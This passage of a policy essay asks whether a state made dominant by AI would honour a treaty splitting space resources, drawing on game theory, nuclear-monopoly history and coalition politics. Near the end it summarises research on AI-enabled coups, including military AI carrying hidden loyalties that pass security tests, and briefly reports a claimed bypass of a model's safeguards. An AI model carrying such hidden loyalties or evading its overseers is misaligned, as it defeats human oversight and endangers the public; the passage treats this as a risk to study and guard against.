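The behavior of the United States after 1945 largely fits this reasoning. It wanted a great deal from Europe, including unity against communism and stable democratic governments, and could not get these by force alone. It accepted joint institutions such as NATO that somewhat limited it, though Ikenberry concedes that the actual restraints were minimal. In East Asia it was even more dominant and wanted less, so it made pacts with individual countries and kept more freedom for itself. Ikenberry also notes that East Asia lacked a group of roughly equal states that could join a common alliance, so the comparison does not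 isolate the effect of need on restraint.

Latin America provides a harder case for realists, because the states there were far weaker than the United States and had no ally able to protect them. Friedman and Long's *Soft Balancing in the Americas* describes how these states tried between 1898 and 1936 to end US military interventions by establishing international norms against them. In 1936 the United States signed a protocol renouncing intervention in the region. By then the occupations had become costly and unpopular at home, so foreign pressure was not its only reason to sign. But it helped overthrow the government of Guatemala in 1954 and sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965.

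### What might hold after dominance

Coalitions, sabotage and embargoes could protect a space agreement only while the leader could still lose the AI race. They might slow the leader down, or persuade it to accept inspections and a joint force. Once it had a decisive advantage, it could defeat the coalition, protect its data centres from sabotage, and make or seize whatever the embargo denied it.

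The threat of nuclear retaliation might restrain the leader for longer, because the leader would have to be almost certain it had disarmed its rivals before acting as if it had. It could hold a decisive advantage for years without daring to rely on it. Rivals' cities would be fairly safe during that time, but the leader could still take their share of the asteroids.

Legitimacy could remain a source of leverage after all of these are gone if the leader wanted something that machines could not supply, such as other people's sincere approval. Weaker states could withhold that approval, but this leverage would depend entirely on the leader wanting it.

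## Would the lead last, and would fear of later retaliation restrain the leader?

A leader that can ignore its rivals this year may still have to face them in twenty years. The Melians warned the Athenians of this in 416 BC. Eleven years later Athens lost its last fleet, and with it the war. Xenophon, an Athenian historian of the period, wrote that nobody in the city slept on the night the news arrived, because the people expected to suffer what they had done to Melos. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused.

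Athens' fear of retaliation came too late to help the Melians. Such fear can protect a weaker party only if the leader feels it before breaking their agreement and it outweighs what the leader would gain by doing so.

### Promises between parties who meet again

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod called this kind of restraint the shadow of the future. Each side keeps a deal because it expects to meet the other again, and the other may then reward or punish it. One of Axelrod's examples is the Western Front in the First World War, where units that faced each other for months often shot to miss.

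Suppose a leader receives R in every period in which both sides keep an agreement. If it breaks the agreement, it receives T once, and then P in every later period because the other side stops cooperating. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − δ) today, and breaking it is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). The leader does at least as well by keeping it if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose the leader gets 10 in the period when it breaks the agreement (T) and 6 in each period when both sides keep it (R). If it would get only 2 per period after cooperation breaks down, the agreement can hold as long as the discount factor is at least 0.5. If it would still get 5, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. If it would get 6.5, the agreement cannot hold however patient the leader is, because the leader does better after the breakdown than under the agreement.

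That last case resembles dominance. A result in game theory called the folk theorem holds, roughly, that if the players are patient enough, repeated dealings can sustain any division that gives each of them more than it could secure if all the others did everything they could to hurt it. A dominant actor could secure nearly everything even then, so the theorem supports only deals that leave it nearly everything, which an equal split of the solar system would not. Even between equals, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, since two sides that expect each other to cheat can go on cheating forever.

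### A small chance of losing the lead

The calculation changes if the leader might later lose its position. As an illustration, suppose that breaking the agreement gains the leader g in every period while its lead lasts. In each period there is a chance q that the lead ends for good. From the next period on, the others make the leader worse off by L per period than it would have been if it had kept its word. Breaking the agreement then pays when

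g > δqL/(1 − δ)

The right side is the chance of a reversal multiplied by the present cost of being punished forever.

| Chance per period that the lead ends (q) | Average length of the lead | Gain needed if δ = 0.9 | Gain needed if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 periods | 0.45L | 4.95L |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 0.09L | 0.99L |
| 0.001 | 1,000 periods | 0.009L | 0.099L |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a leader with a one-in-twenty chance of losing its lead each period would need to gain almost half of L to make a breach worthwhile. If the chance is one in a thousand, a gain of less than a hundredth of L is enough. A more patient leader has more to fear, because it gives more weight to the long period after its fall.

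The leader's values also affect how much it has to fear. In Moorhouse's example, an equal split gives each side 5,000 units. Suppose that a breach would bring the leader 10,000 units until a reversal left it with 1. If it values every unit equally, g and L are almost the same, so at a discount factor of 0.9 it would break the agreement once q fell below about 11%. On Moorhouse's logarithmic measure, the second 5,000 units add only 0.30 to its utility, while a fall from 5,000 to 1 would reduce it by 3.70. The leader would then break the agreement only once q fell below about 0.9%.

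A leader can choose when to break an agreement, so either of these leaders might keep it for years and break it once the danger had passed. Good conduct during a close race would give the weaker side little evidence of what the leader would do afterwards.

Realists expect the next dominant state to ignore the agreement anyway. If they are right, L is zero, and the current leader loses nothing by breaking the agreement first.

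Fear of a reversal can also make a leader more dangerous, because it gives the leader a reason to prevent one. Suppose a breach would gain the leader 2 per period, L is 10, q is 0.05 and δ is 0.9. A breach would be worthwhile only if it gained more than 4.5 per period, so the leader keeps the agreement. But if the leader could make its lead permanent, the same breach would be worth 20 today, and it would accept a loss of up to 20 to remove the danger. It might attack its rivals, or take the resources they would need to recover.

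### Would the others catch up?

The value of q depends largely on technological diffusion. In the Forethought essay on economic dominance, Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. A country at the frontier has to invent new technology, while the countries behind it can copy it. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly for this reason.

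AI already spreads this way. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A rival can also buy access to a model and train its own on the outputs, or buy a robot and take it apart.

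The leader's own companies would have commercial reasons to spread the technology. Soon after AGI, American companies would have abundant AI labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers would still be in other countries. The most profitable use of that labour might be to show workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer, and Chinese companies might win the customers instead.

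Davidson therefore thinks that blocking diffusion would take a large and well-coordinated effort. A bloc of democracies might do it by extending the present controls on chip exports, or a small group might do it after seizing power in a coup and running the state with obedient AIs. In the second case, the leader with the least to fear from later retaliation would already have overturned its own country's constitution, which suggests that it might not keep its treaties either.

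In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a leader could stay ahead by keeping discoveries secret, even if the rest of the world together discovered more. Suppose one project makes 12 discoveries a year, nine others make 10 each, and all of them publish half, which everyone can use. The leader keeps 6 discoveries secret each year and each rival keeps 5, so its lead over each rival grows by one discovery a year, although it makes only 12 of the 102 discoveries. If discoveries also speed up research, the gap grows faster.

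This result depends on the rivals keeping secrets from one another. If they pooled them, they would have 45 a year against the leader's 6. Kokotajlo replies that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to pool than trade is. Kokotajlo adds that a coalition that succeeded would be another project that could become dominant.

The faster technology advances, the shorter the lead an actor needs to become dominant. Kokotajlo starts from a forecast that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and claims that several times in the last 300 years one state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. At the forecast speeds, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead. Kokotajlo estimates a chance of at least 30% that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage under these conditions.

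The 30-year rule is an argument by analogy, and nuclear weapons have weakened it. No state today could conquer the world of the mid-1990s, because that world had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Kokotajlo also equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of ordinary progress, but the same conversion gives 5 to 50 years. The lead would equal 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

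Kokotajlo mainly replies to the case for diffusion by arguing that leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, because they depend on people and institutions that work at human speed. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but Samuel Slater still left for America in 1789 with the design of a cotton mill memorized. Kokotajlo accepts that the bans failed, but thinks a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project would.

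In the 2019 version of this argument, people still staff the project. If AIs replaced them, a foreign government would have few or no employees to recruit as spies, and the project could probably prevent leaks by its AIs more easily than leaks by a whole industry of people. Its lead in AI might also help it keep hackers out. But technology can also spread through the company's sales abroad. Replacing the staff would not stop those sales, and Davidson's argument relies mainly on them.

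The dispute then depends on whether copying would speed up as much as invention. Suppose a rival normally needs six months to copy a new product. If the leader's progress became 100 times as fast and copying did not speed up, the leader would be 50 years of ordinary progress ahead when the rival finished. If copying also became 100 times as fast, the rival would need less than two days. Copying should speed up about as much as invention if the rival has equally good AI, since a finished product gives it clues that the inventor lacked. During explosive progress, a rival whose AI is six months behind would copy much more slowly and might finish after the product was obsolete.

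Such a lead could still be temporary. Davidson notes that a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that the others would then catch up unless the leader had used its lead to take more resources, above all in space. A rival might catch up in AI much earlier if software stopped improving before most of the new factories were built. So q could be very low during the fastest progress and rise later. A leader that expected this would have a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to act before the others recovered.

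### The American nuclear monopoly

The best historical evidence comes from the American monopoly on atomic weapons. It lasted just over four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. American leaders knew it would end but disagreed about when. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, guessed that the Soviet Union would need up to 20 years to build its own. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the programme's scientific leaders, had estimated in 1944 that a capable country could do it in three or four.

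In the reversal model, with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a breach must gain 0.45L to be worthwhile if the lead is expected to last 20 years, and 2.25L if it is expected to last four. Two well-informed people's estimates of how much the United States had to fear could therefore have differed by a factor of five.

In 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the test came several years earlier. American intelligence gave no warning of it, according to a review in War on the Rocks of Houghton's history of atomic spying. Soviet spies had obtained a design from inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own reactors. A country that stole an AI model might likewise lack the chips to make full use of it.

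The United States did back out of one agreement during these years. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised in 1944 that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war. Septimus Paul's *Nuclear Rivals* (2000) examines how the United States became less willing to honour such promises once it had the bomb. In 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic information, though many of its members did not know that the agreement existed. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952, and the Americans resumed close cooperation only in 1958, a year after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. This is much as a realist would expect, because Britain depended on American money and protection and could do little to retaliate.

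The United States was more cautious towards the Soviet Union. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman promised to keep the secret of the atomic bomb until there was a way to control it. Talks on international control began in 1946 and failed. Holloway finds that Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, but they could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin became less willing to compromise because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

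Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could strike a country preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that President Truman should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Truman did not adopt the idea, and later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". In 1950 the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he publicly recommended a preventive war.

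The idea also had supporters outside the armed forces. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* reviews George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), which counts Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the advocates of preventive war. Russell wanted the United States to threaten war, and fight one if necessary, before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, because he thought a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. Open advocates were few, but private support may have been broader. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realised, which Trachtenberg himself had doubted before doing the research. Betts finds the work valuable but a little too sympathetic to the case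 for preventive war.

### Why the United States held back

The fullest official explanation is in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950. *NSC 68* considered a deliberate war against the Soviet Union and rejected it for several reasons. Atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would think the war unjust, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards.

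The military reason was serious. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In 1949 a committee of officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but might unite the population against the United States. Gentile and Holloway show that planners expected a long war in which armies would have to fight their way across Europe. The American lead was never decisive by Bostrom's definition.

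Quester gives more weight to the moral reason, and argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Evidence from the monopoly years cannot show whether the moral or the military reason mattered more, because both favored restraint. The next few years provide slightly better evidence. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that the aim of the 1950 paper was military superiority so great that the Soviet Union would retreat without a fight. After a two-year build-up, the United States was far stronger by the end of 1952, but it never carried out the policy.

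That looks like restraint by a leader at the height of its power, but it may have other explanations. Truman was about to leave office when the build-up took effect, and John Foster Dulles, the next secretary of state, opposed an aggressive policy. The Soviet Union also had some atomic bombs by then. Moral scruple still seems to have played a part, and President Eisenhower evidently felt bound by a norm he did not share. Holloway quotes him complaining in 1953 that a "tabu" surrounded the use of atomic weapons and would have to be destroyed.

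There is little fear of later revenge in this record. The shrinking lead made war more attractive to some officials, because they expected to be much less safe once it was gone. Trachtenberg named an earlier study of the period "A Wasting Asset" after this view of the American advantage. The National Security Council expected that by 1954 a Soviet surprise attack could seriously damage vital centres of the United States. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), President Kennedy put the risk of disaster in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A future leader could conclude from these events that the United States should have struck while it was ahead.

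AI could also remove some of the obstacles that held the Americans back from preventive war. Quester doubted that such a war would have settled the problem for good, since the United States would have had to stop every other country from building a bomb. The 1950 paper described the task of restoring order afterwards as appalling. A dominant actor with millions of robots and AI inspectors might find both tasks manageable, though its leaders or public might still object on moral grounds.

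### Would the leader know that its lead was decisive?

The American planners could at least count their bombs and estimate what each would destroy. An AI leader might rely on new "wonder-weapons", whose exact form is almost by definition impossible to predict, according to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. A leader that could not predict what form its weapons would take might also fail to foresee how they would go wrong.

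Leaders also misjudge their rivals. In 1949 the Americans overestimated their lead in nuclear weapons. About ten years later many of them thought they were behind in long-range missiles, until satellites showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful. A leader in AI could make either mistake, since a rival's best model may be in a data centre that looks like any other.

Doubt about whether the lead will last restrains a leader less as time passes. Suppose the leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be permanent or to have a 0.05 probability of ending in each period. The chance of a reversal in the first period is then 0.025, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the leader must gain 0.225L from a breach for it to be worthwhile. Every period without a reversal is evidence that the lead is permanent, so the necessary gain falls to about 0.12L after 20 periods and about 0.03L after 50.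 A leader that kept an agreement out of caution could therefore break it much later, even if its values and strength had not changed.

Weaker states could try to keep the leader unsure of their strength by hiding weapons, dispersing research or exaggerating what they have. But Moorhouse's proposal that the two powers grow in step requires each to see the other's strength. A state that opened its laboratories and arsenals to inspectors would help the deal work, but would also show the leader when it had nothing more to fear from that state.

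## Is the winner a single actor with a single will?

The unitary actor assumption treats a state or coalition as one agent with one set of goals. This makes it easy to model how a leader weighs the gains from breaking an agreement against the danger of a later reversal, because the leader has one discount factor, one estimate of the danger and one set of values. Real governments contain thousands of people who disagree about all three.

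The realist argument assumes in two places that the winner acts with a single will. First, a country must act together well enough to become dominant, for instance by keeping its technology from rivals. Second, the argument concludes that only the winner's values would decide which agreements survive, which makes sense only if some person or group inside the winner can make its values prevail. Otherwise the outcome also depends on who can give orders and who can refuse them. That could help or hurt the weaker side, because a legislature might stop a president from seizing the weaker side's asteroids or from handing them over.

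### One crisis, three explanations

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained that choice in three ways:

- As the choice of a rational government, the blockade put pressure on Moscow without starting a war.
- As the output of large organizations, it depended on their routines, which limited what leaders knew and could order. Officials decided on 4 October to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but it flew only on 14 October, partly because the air force and the CIA disputed whose pilot should fly it.
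- As the result of bargaining between officials, it reflected who argued for what. The Joint Chiefs wanted air strikes, while the president's brother Robert Kennedy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to favour a blockade.

The Soviet side was no more unified. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow.

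A dominant state could break a space treaty without any leader deciding to abandon it. For example, a mining agency that rewarded its managers for output might keep expanding past the agreed boundary.

Allison's three models have been hard to test, and critics have found other faults in them. Bendor and Hammond's *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) examined the logic of all three and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis still did not explain it. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that the president's own values matter more than the bargaining model suggests, because the president appoints the heads of the agencies and chooses which of them to listen to.

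If Krasner is right, treating the winner as a single actor is a fair approximation for decisions large enough to reach its top leaders. Taking half the solar system in one step would be such a decision, but a long series of small encroachments might not be.

### Promises and politics at home

A leader who negotiates abroad also has to satisfy people at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. The agreements that a country's legislature and other powerful groups would accept make up its "win-set", and two countries can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose the US Senate would ratify any treaty that gave the United States at least 45% of space resources, and China's leaders would accept any that gave China at least 40%. Both sides could then approve any American share from 45% to 60%. If the Senate insisted on at least 55%, American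 negotiators could use that demand to get better terms, but the talks would be more likely to fail.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary from involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so, which is what realists expect of a dominant one. It defects involuntarily when it cannot get its own side to carry out what it promised. President Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles and wanted the United States to join the treaty's League of Nations, but the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. The leader of a dominant country could likewise want to keep a promise and be unable to.

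Domestic politics can also help a promise survive. In 1977 President Carter agreed to hand the Panama Canal to Panama at the end of 1999. The Senate approved the handover with one vote to spare, and three later presidents kept to it, even though the United States was vastly stronger than Panama and invaded it in 1989. Opponents who had nearly blocked the treaty would have needed much more support to undo it. But the canal was worth far less than half the solar system, and hostile Panamanians could have sabotaged it.

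Putnam opens with the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Each government had a faction that already wanted to do what foreign governments were asking, and Putnam argued that the deal let those factions win. A space treaty might similarly strengthen officials who favoured restraint, if they still had influence after their country became dominant. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, challenges Putnam's theory with archival research on the talks over Vietnam.

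Leaders may also lose support at home for breaking their word. Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support, and that this risk makes the threat more believable. Michael Tomz tested the first claim in 2007 by asking Americans to judge an imaginary president. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to repel an invasion and then did nothing than when the president stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that real leaders seldom make threats that clear, and that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches earlier words.

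The winner's citizens might punish a president who kept a space treaty, because breaking it could bring them an enormous gain. Domestic restraint also depends on elections, courts and a legislature that can refuse the president, as the US Senate did in the 1980s when it resisted a new interpretation of the treaty on missile defences.

### Who controls the technology now?

Keeping technology from rivals long enough to outgrow them would take a united national effort. In the Forethought essay on economic dominance, Davidson writes that the United States is "not (currently!) coordinated in this way". Shutting out other democracies would also offend many Americans who value freedom and justice. Davidson expects a single company to coordinate more easily than a country.

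The US government is far from controlling AI as a single actor, as its dispute with Anthropic shows. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk". Two months later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was using Anthropic's most powerful model. This closely resembles Allison's picture of a government whose parts pursue their own business.

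The White House was no more consistent. In early June it issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI models (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

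David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said an outside partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed, saying the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order. Days later he was leading talks at the G7 summit about widening access to advanced models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The government then retreated, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It let a select group of American organizations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

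The government had shut down two leading models in an evening, so it clearly had power over Anthropic. But it could not necessarily direct the company's work, and to gain a decisive advantage it would need Anthropic's engineers and models to work for its purposes. Rozenshtein points out that export controls of this kind could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government, and over time drive away the foreign talent that American AI depends on.

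The courts were divided too. Over the summer a judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally under a different rule, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. If that fear is justified, a company's values could keep restraining a government from inside the government's own systems.

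### Companies on the frontier

Governments may find it harder still to control the companies that take them into space. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, calculate that in 2025 SpaceX launched close to 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide and 94% of the American total. That year, 72% of SpaceX's launches carried satellites for its own Starlink internet service.

Marcuzzi and Terzi call a government in this position "structurally dependent" on its champion. The government could regulate the company, but doing so might slow it down in the competition with China. In 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which the United States relied on to reach the International Space Station. Musk backed down within hours, so the episode is better evidence of the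 government's dependence than of the company's power to defy it.

Marcuzzi and Terzi draw a comparison with the chartered companies that European states sent to Asia from around 1600. The English East India Company's charter empowered it to make treaties, govern territory and wage war. The Dutch East India Company used similar powers in ways that worked against its own government's diplomacy. In 1623 its officials on the island of Ambon executed employees of the English company, and the Dutch company then resisted a settlement for decades, even though the two governments had common enemies in Europe. A foreign government could not rely on the Dutch Republic's promises in Asia if the company would not keep them.

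Governments were slow to regain control. In 1693, when nearly a quarter of its members held shares in the English company, Parliament discussed taking the company over and voted against it. In 1783 the company argued that the land it had acquired in India was its own property, even though the government had spent an enormous sum defending it. The British government took direct control of the company's territories only in 1858. A company that had built mines and factories in the asteroid belt could also argue that what it had acquired there was its own property, even if its government had promised half the belt to China.

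Unlike the East India Company, a space company has no population to conquer and tax. Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge this, but they think it changes what companies do on a frontier more than how they accumulate power there. A more important difference for the next few decades is that SpaceX's factories and launch sites are on American soil, whereas the East India Company had an army thousands of miles from London. A space company would be in a comparable position only once its machines could run and repair themselves without supplies from Earth.

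China has less of this problem. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation had 93% of the Chinese launch market in 2025. If China became dominant, its government could probably keep or break a space treaty more easily than the American government could.

### When nobody is left to refuse

AI might end many of these divisions by replacing the people who cause them. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, but elite units refused to take part, and the coup collapsed after three days.

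In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. Forethought's *Our research* summarises three ways a coup could happen. Military or political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build in secret loyalties, for instance in military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy and persuade others until they were strong enough to take over.

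This makes today's quarrels between companies, agencies and courts less reassuring. The technology that made a country dominant could also unite it under one person, perhaps within the same few years. Stefan Torges, another Forethought researcher, sees a danger even if nobody plots to seize power. He argues that companies cannot police how armies and intelligence services use AI, legislatures largely cannot see it, and once machines have replaced soldiers and officials, there might be nobody left to refuse an unlawful order. The US government has already begun to remove companies as a source of refusal. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June 2026 required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

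Military AI that replaced people could still refuse some orders. Developers could train it to reject unlawful ones, and it might be harder to bribe or frighten than a human officer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable ones, and buying critical systems from more than one supplier. A would-be dictator who replaced the army with machines would also take a risk, because few people could stop the machines if they turned out to have goals of their own.

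A successful coup would give the winner the single will that the realist argument assumes, but that will would probably not be the will of the government that signed the treaty. The weaker side would have negotiated with a president and a legislature, and would then have to ask someone it had not negotiated with to honour the treaty.

### The precedent problem

If the winner is a coalition, its members also have to fear one another. After 51 of Davidson's 100 equal parties have outgrown the rest, 26 of those 51 can outgrow the other 25. Bare majorities can keep repeating this until 14 parties are left, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2.

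If chance decides who stays, each of the original 100 parties has a 2% chance of finishing with half of everything. Its expected share is 1%, the same as in an equal split. But suppose there are 10,000 units to divide and each loser keeps one. On Moorhouse's logarithmic measure, an equal split gives each party a utility of 2, while the gamble gives it an expected utility of about 0.07, so parties that fear losing should refuse to start.

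They might start anyway because they accept the risk, as coup plotters do even though a coup makes the next one easier. Davidson also thinks three things could prevent later splits: a shared ideology, a binding promise made with AI's help or, within a single country, the government. Of these, Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing. Early Soviet history is a warning about ideology. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Stalin to defeat Trotsky, Bukharin then helped Stalin defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 Stalin had removed Bukharin too. All of them were Bolsheviks, and each faction justified the next purge in terms of their shared doctrine.

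A coalition might also be safe without such safeguards if its members look ahead. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed coalitions of this kind in 2008. Applied to Davidson's example, their reasoning implies that two equal parties are stable because neither can outgrow the other. Three parties are unstable because two of them can drop the third and then be safe. Four are stable because a breakaway group would need three members, one of whom would then be dropped, and whoever expected to be dropped would refuse to join. By the same reasoning, the next stable sizes are 8, 16, 32 and 64.

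So 64 of the 100 could exclude the other 36 and stop there. Fear of setting a precedent would make the winning coalition larger, but it would not protect the 36. The result also depends on each party knowing in advance who would be dropped next. Parties that did not know might gamble on being among the survivors.

Real coalitions are far less equal. The United States accounts for almost half the output of the bloc of rich democracies that Davidson considers. Once the outsiders had fallen behind, it could outgrow its allies too with only a small further gain. Japan or Australia would have good reason to demand firm guarantees before joining, and would face the same commitment problem as China.

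### Losing control across the light-years

A winner that had united everyone on Earth could still lose that unity by expanding into space. Distance is a modest problem within the solar system. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars (The Space Review gives roughly 4 to 24), so a government could supervise a Martian colony far more closely than London could supervise India in 1750, when a letter took around six months. But light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. A settlement there could abandon its founders' values long before anyone at home found out.

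The founders also could not easily punish it. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, in the Forethought essay on galactic anarchy (2026), consider a future in which defence is easier than attack, so each star system can hold off its neighbours. People could then govern themselves in peace, but nobody could stop a rogue system from wasting resources in a race to claim more stars, creating suffering on an enormous scale, or triggering a physical catastrophe that spread at the speed of light. Delaney and Taylor do not know whether physics allows such a catastrophe. With enough settlements, even rare failures become almost certain. If one star system in a billion went rogue, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would have about 100 rogues.

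Agreements would also be harder to enforce. In one of their examples, Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda each promise to spend resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the deal for two million years before the news reaches him.

Their remedy, taken from a supplement to the *AI 2040* scenario, is for every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony the probe founded. It would monitor industry and new AI systems, prevent a short list of forbidden acts, and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. It could also enforce contracts between distant parties who asked it to. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

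An equal division of the galaxy could in principle last this way, because machines that neither side could overrule would guard the boundary everywhere. But somebody has to write the rules before the probes leave. If one actor is already dominant by then, it can omit the other side's share from the rules.

Delaney and Taylor admit several drawbacks. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could block moral and social progress indefinitely, and rogues could get around rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. If the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could endanger every colony at once. Varied designs would reduce that danger but raise the chance that at least one is flawed and lets a rogue system escape. The nightwatchmen might also have to watch every large factory in every star system, which some people would find incompatible with freedom or privacy.

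One partial answer is to have the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another, but that would not prevent suffering within a galaxy. Delaney and Taylor would not trust any present government with such a system, and they would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

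## How can a powerful state empty a treaty without leaving it?

If a treaty had divided the asteroids in half and a state made dominant by AI wanted more than its share, it could stay in the treaty and reinterpret it to permit taking more, while still claiming to comply. It could often withdraw lawfully instead. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, lets any party leave on a year's notice.

A state that withdraws, however, can no longer demand that the others keep the rules towards it, and everyone knows the day on which it left. If it reinterprets the treaty instead, the others remain bound and there is no clear date of departure. Moorhouse's proposal that two powers retaliate against small breaches depends on their roughly agreeing on what a breach is. If they don't, a government that would rather not confront the leader can say that the legal question is unsettled, while another may support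 the new reading because it benefits too.

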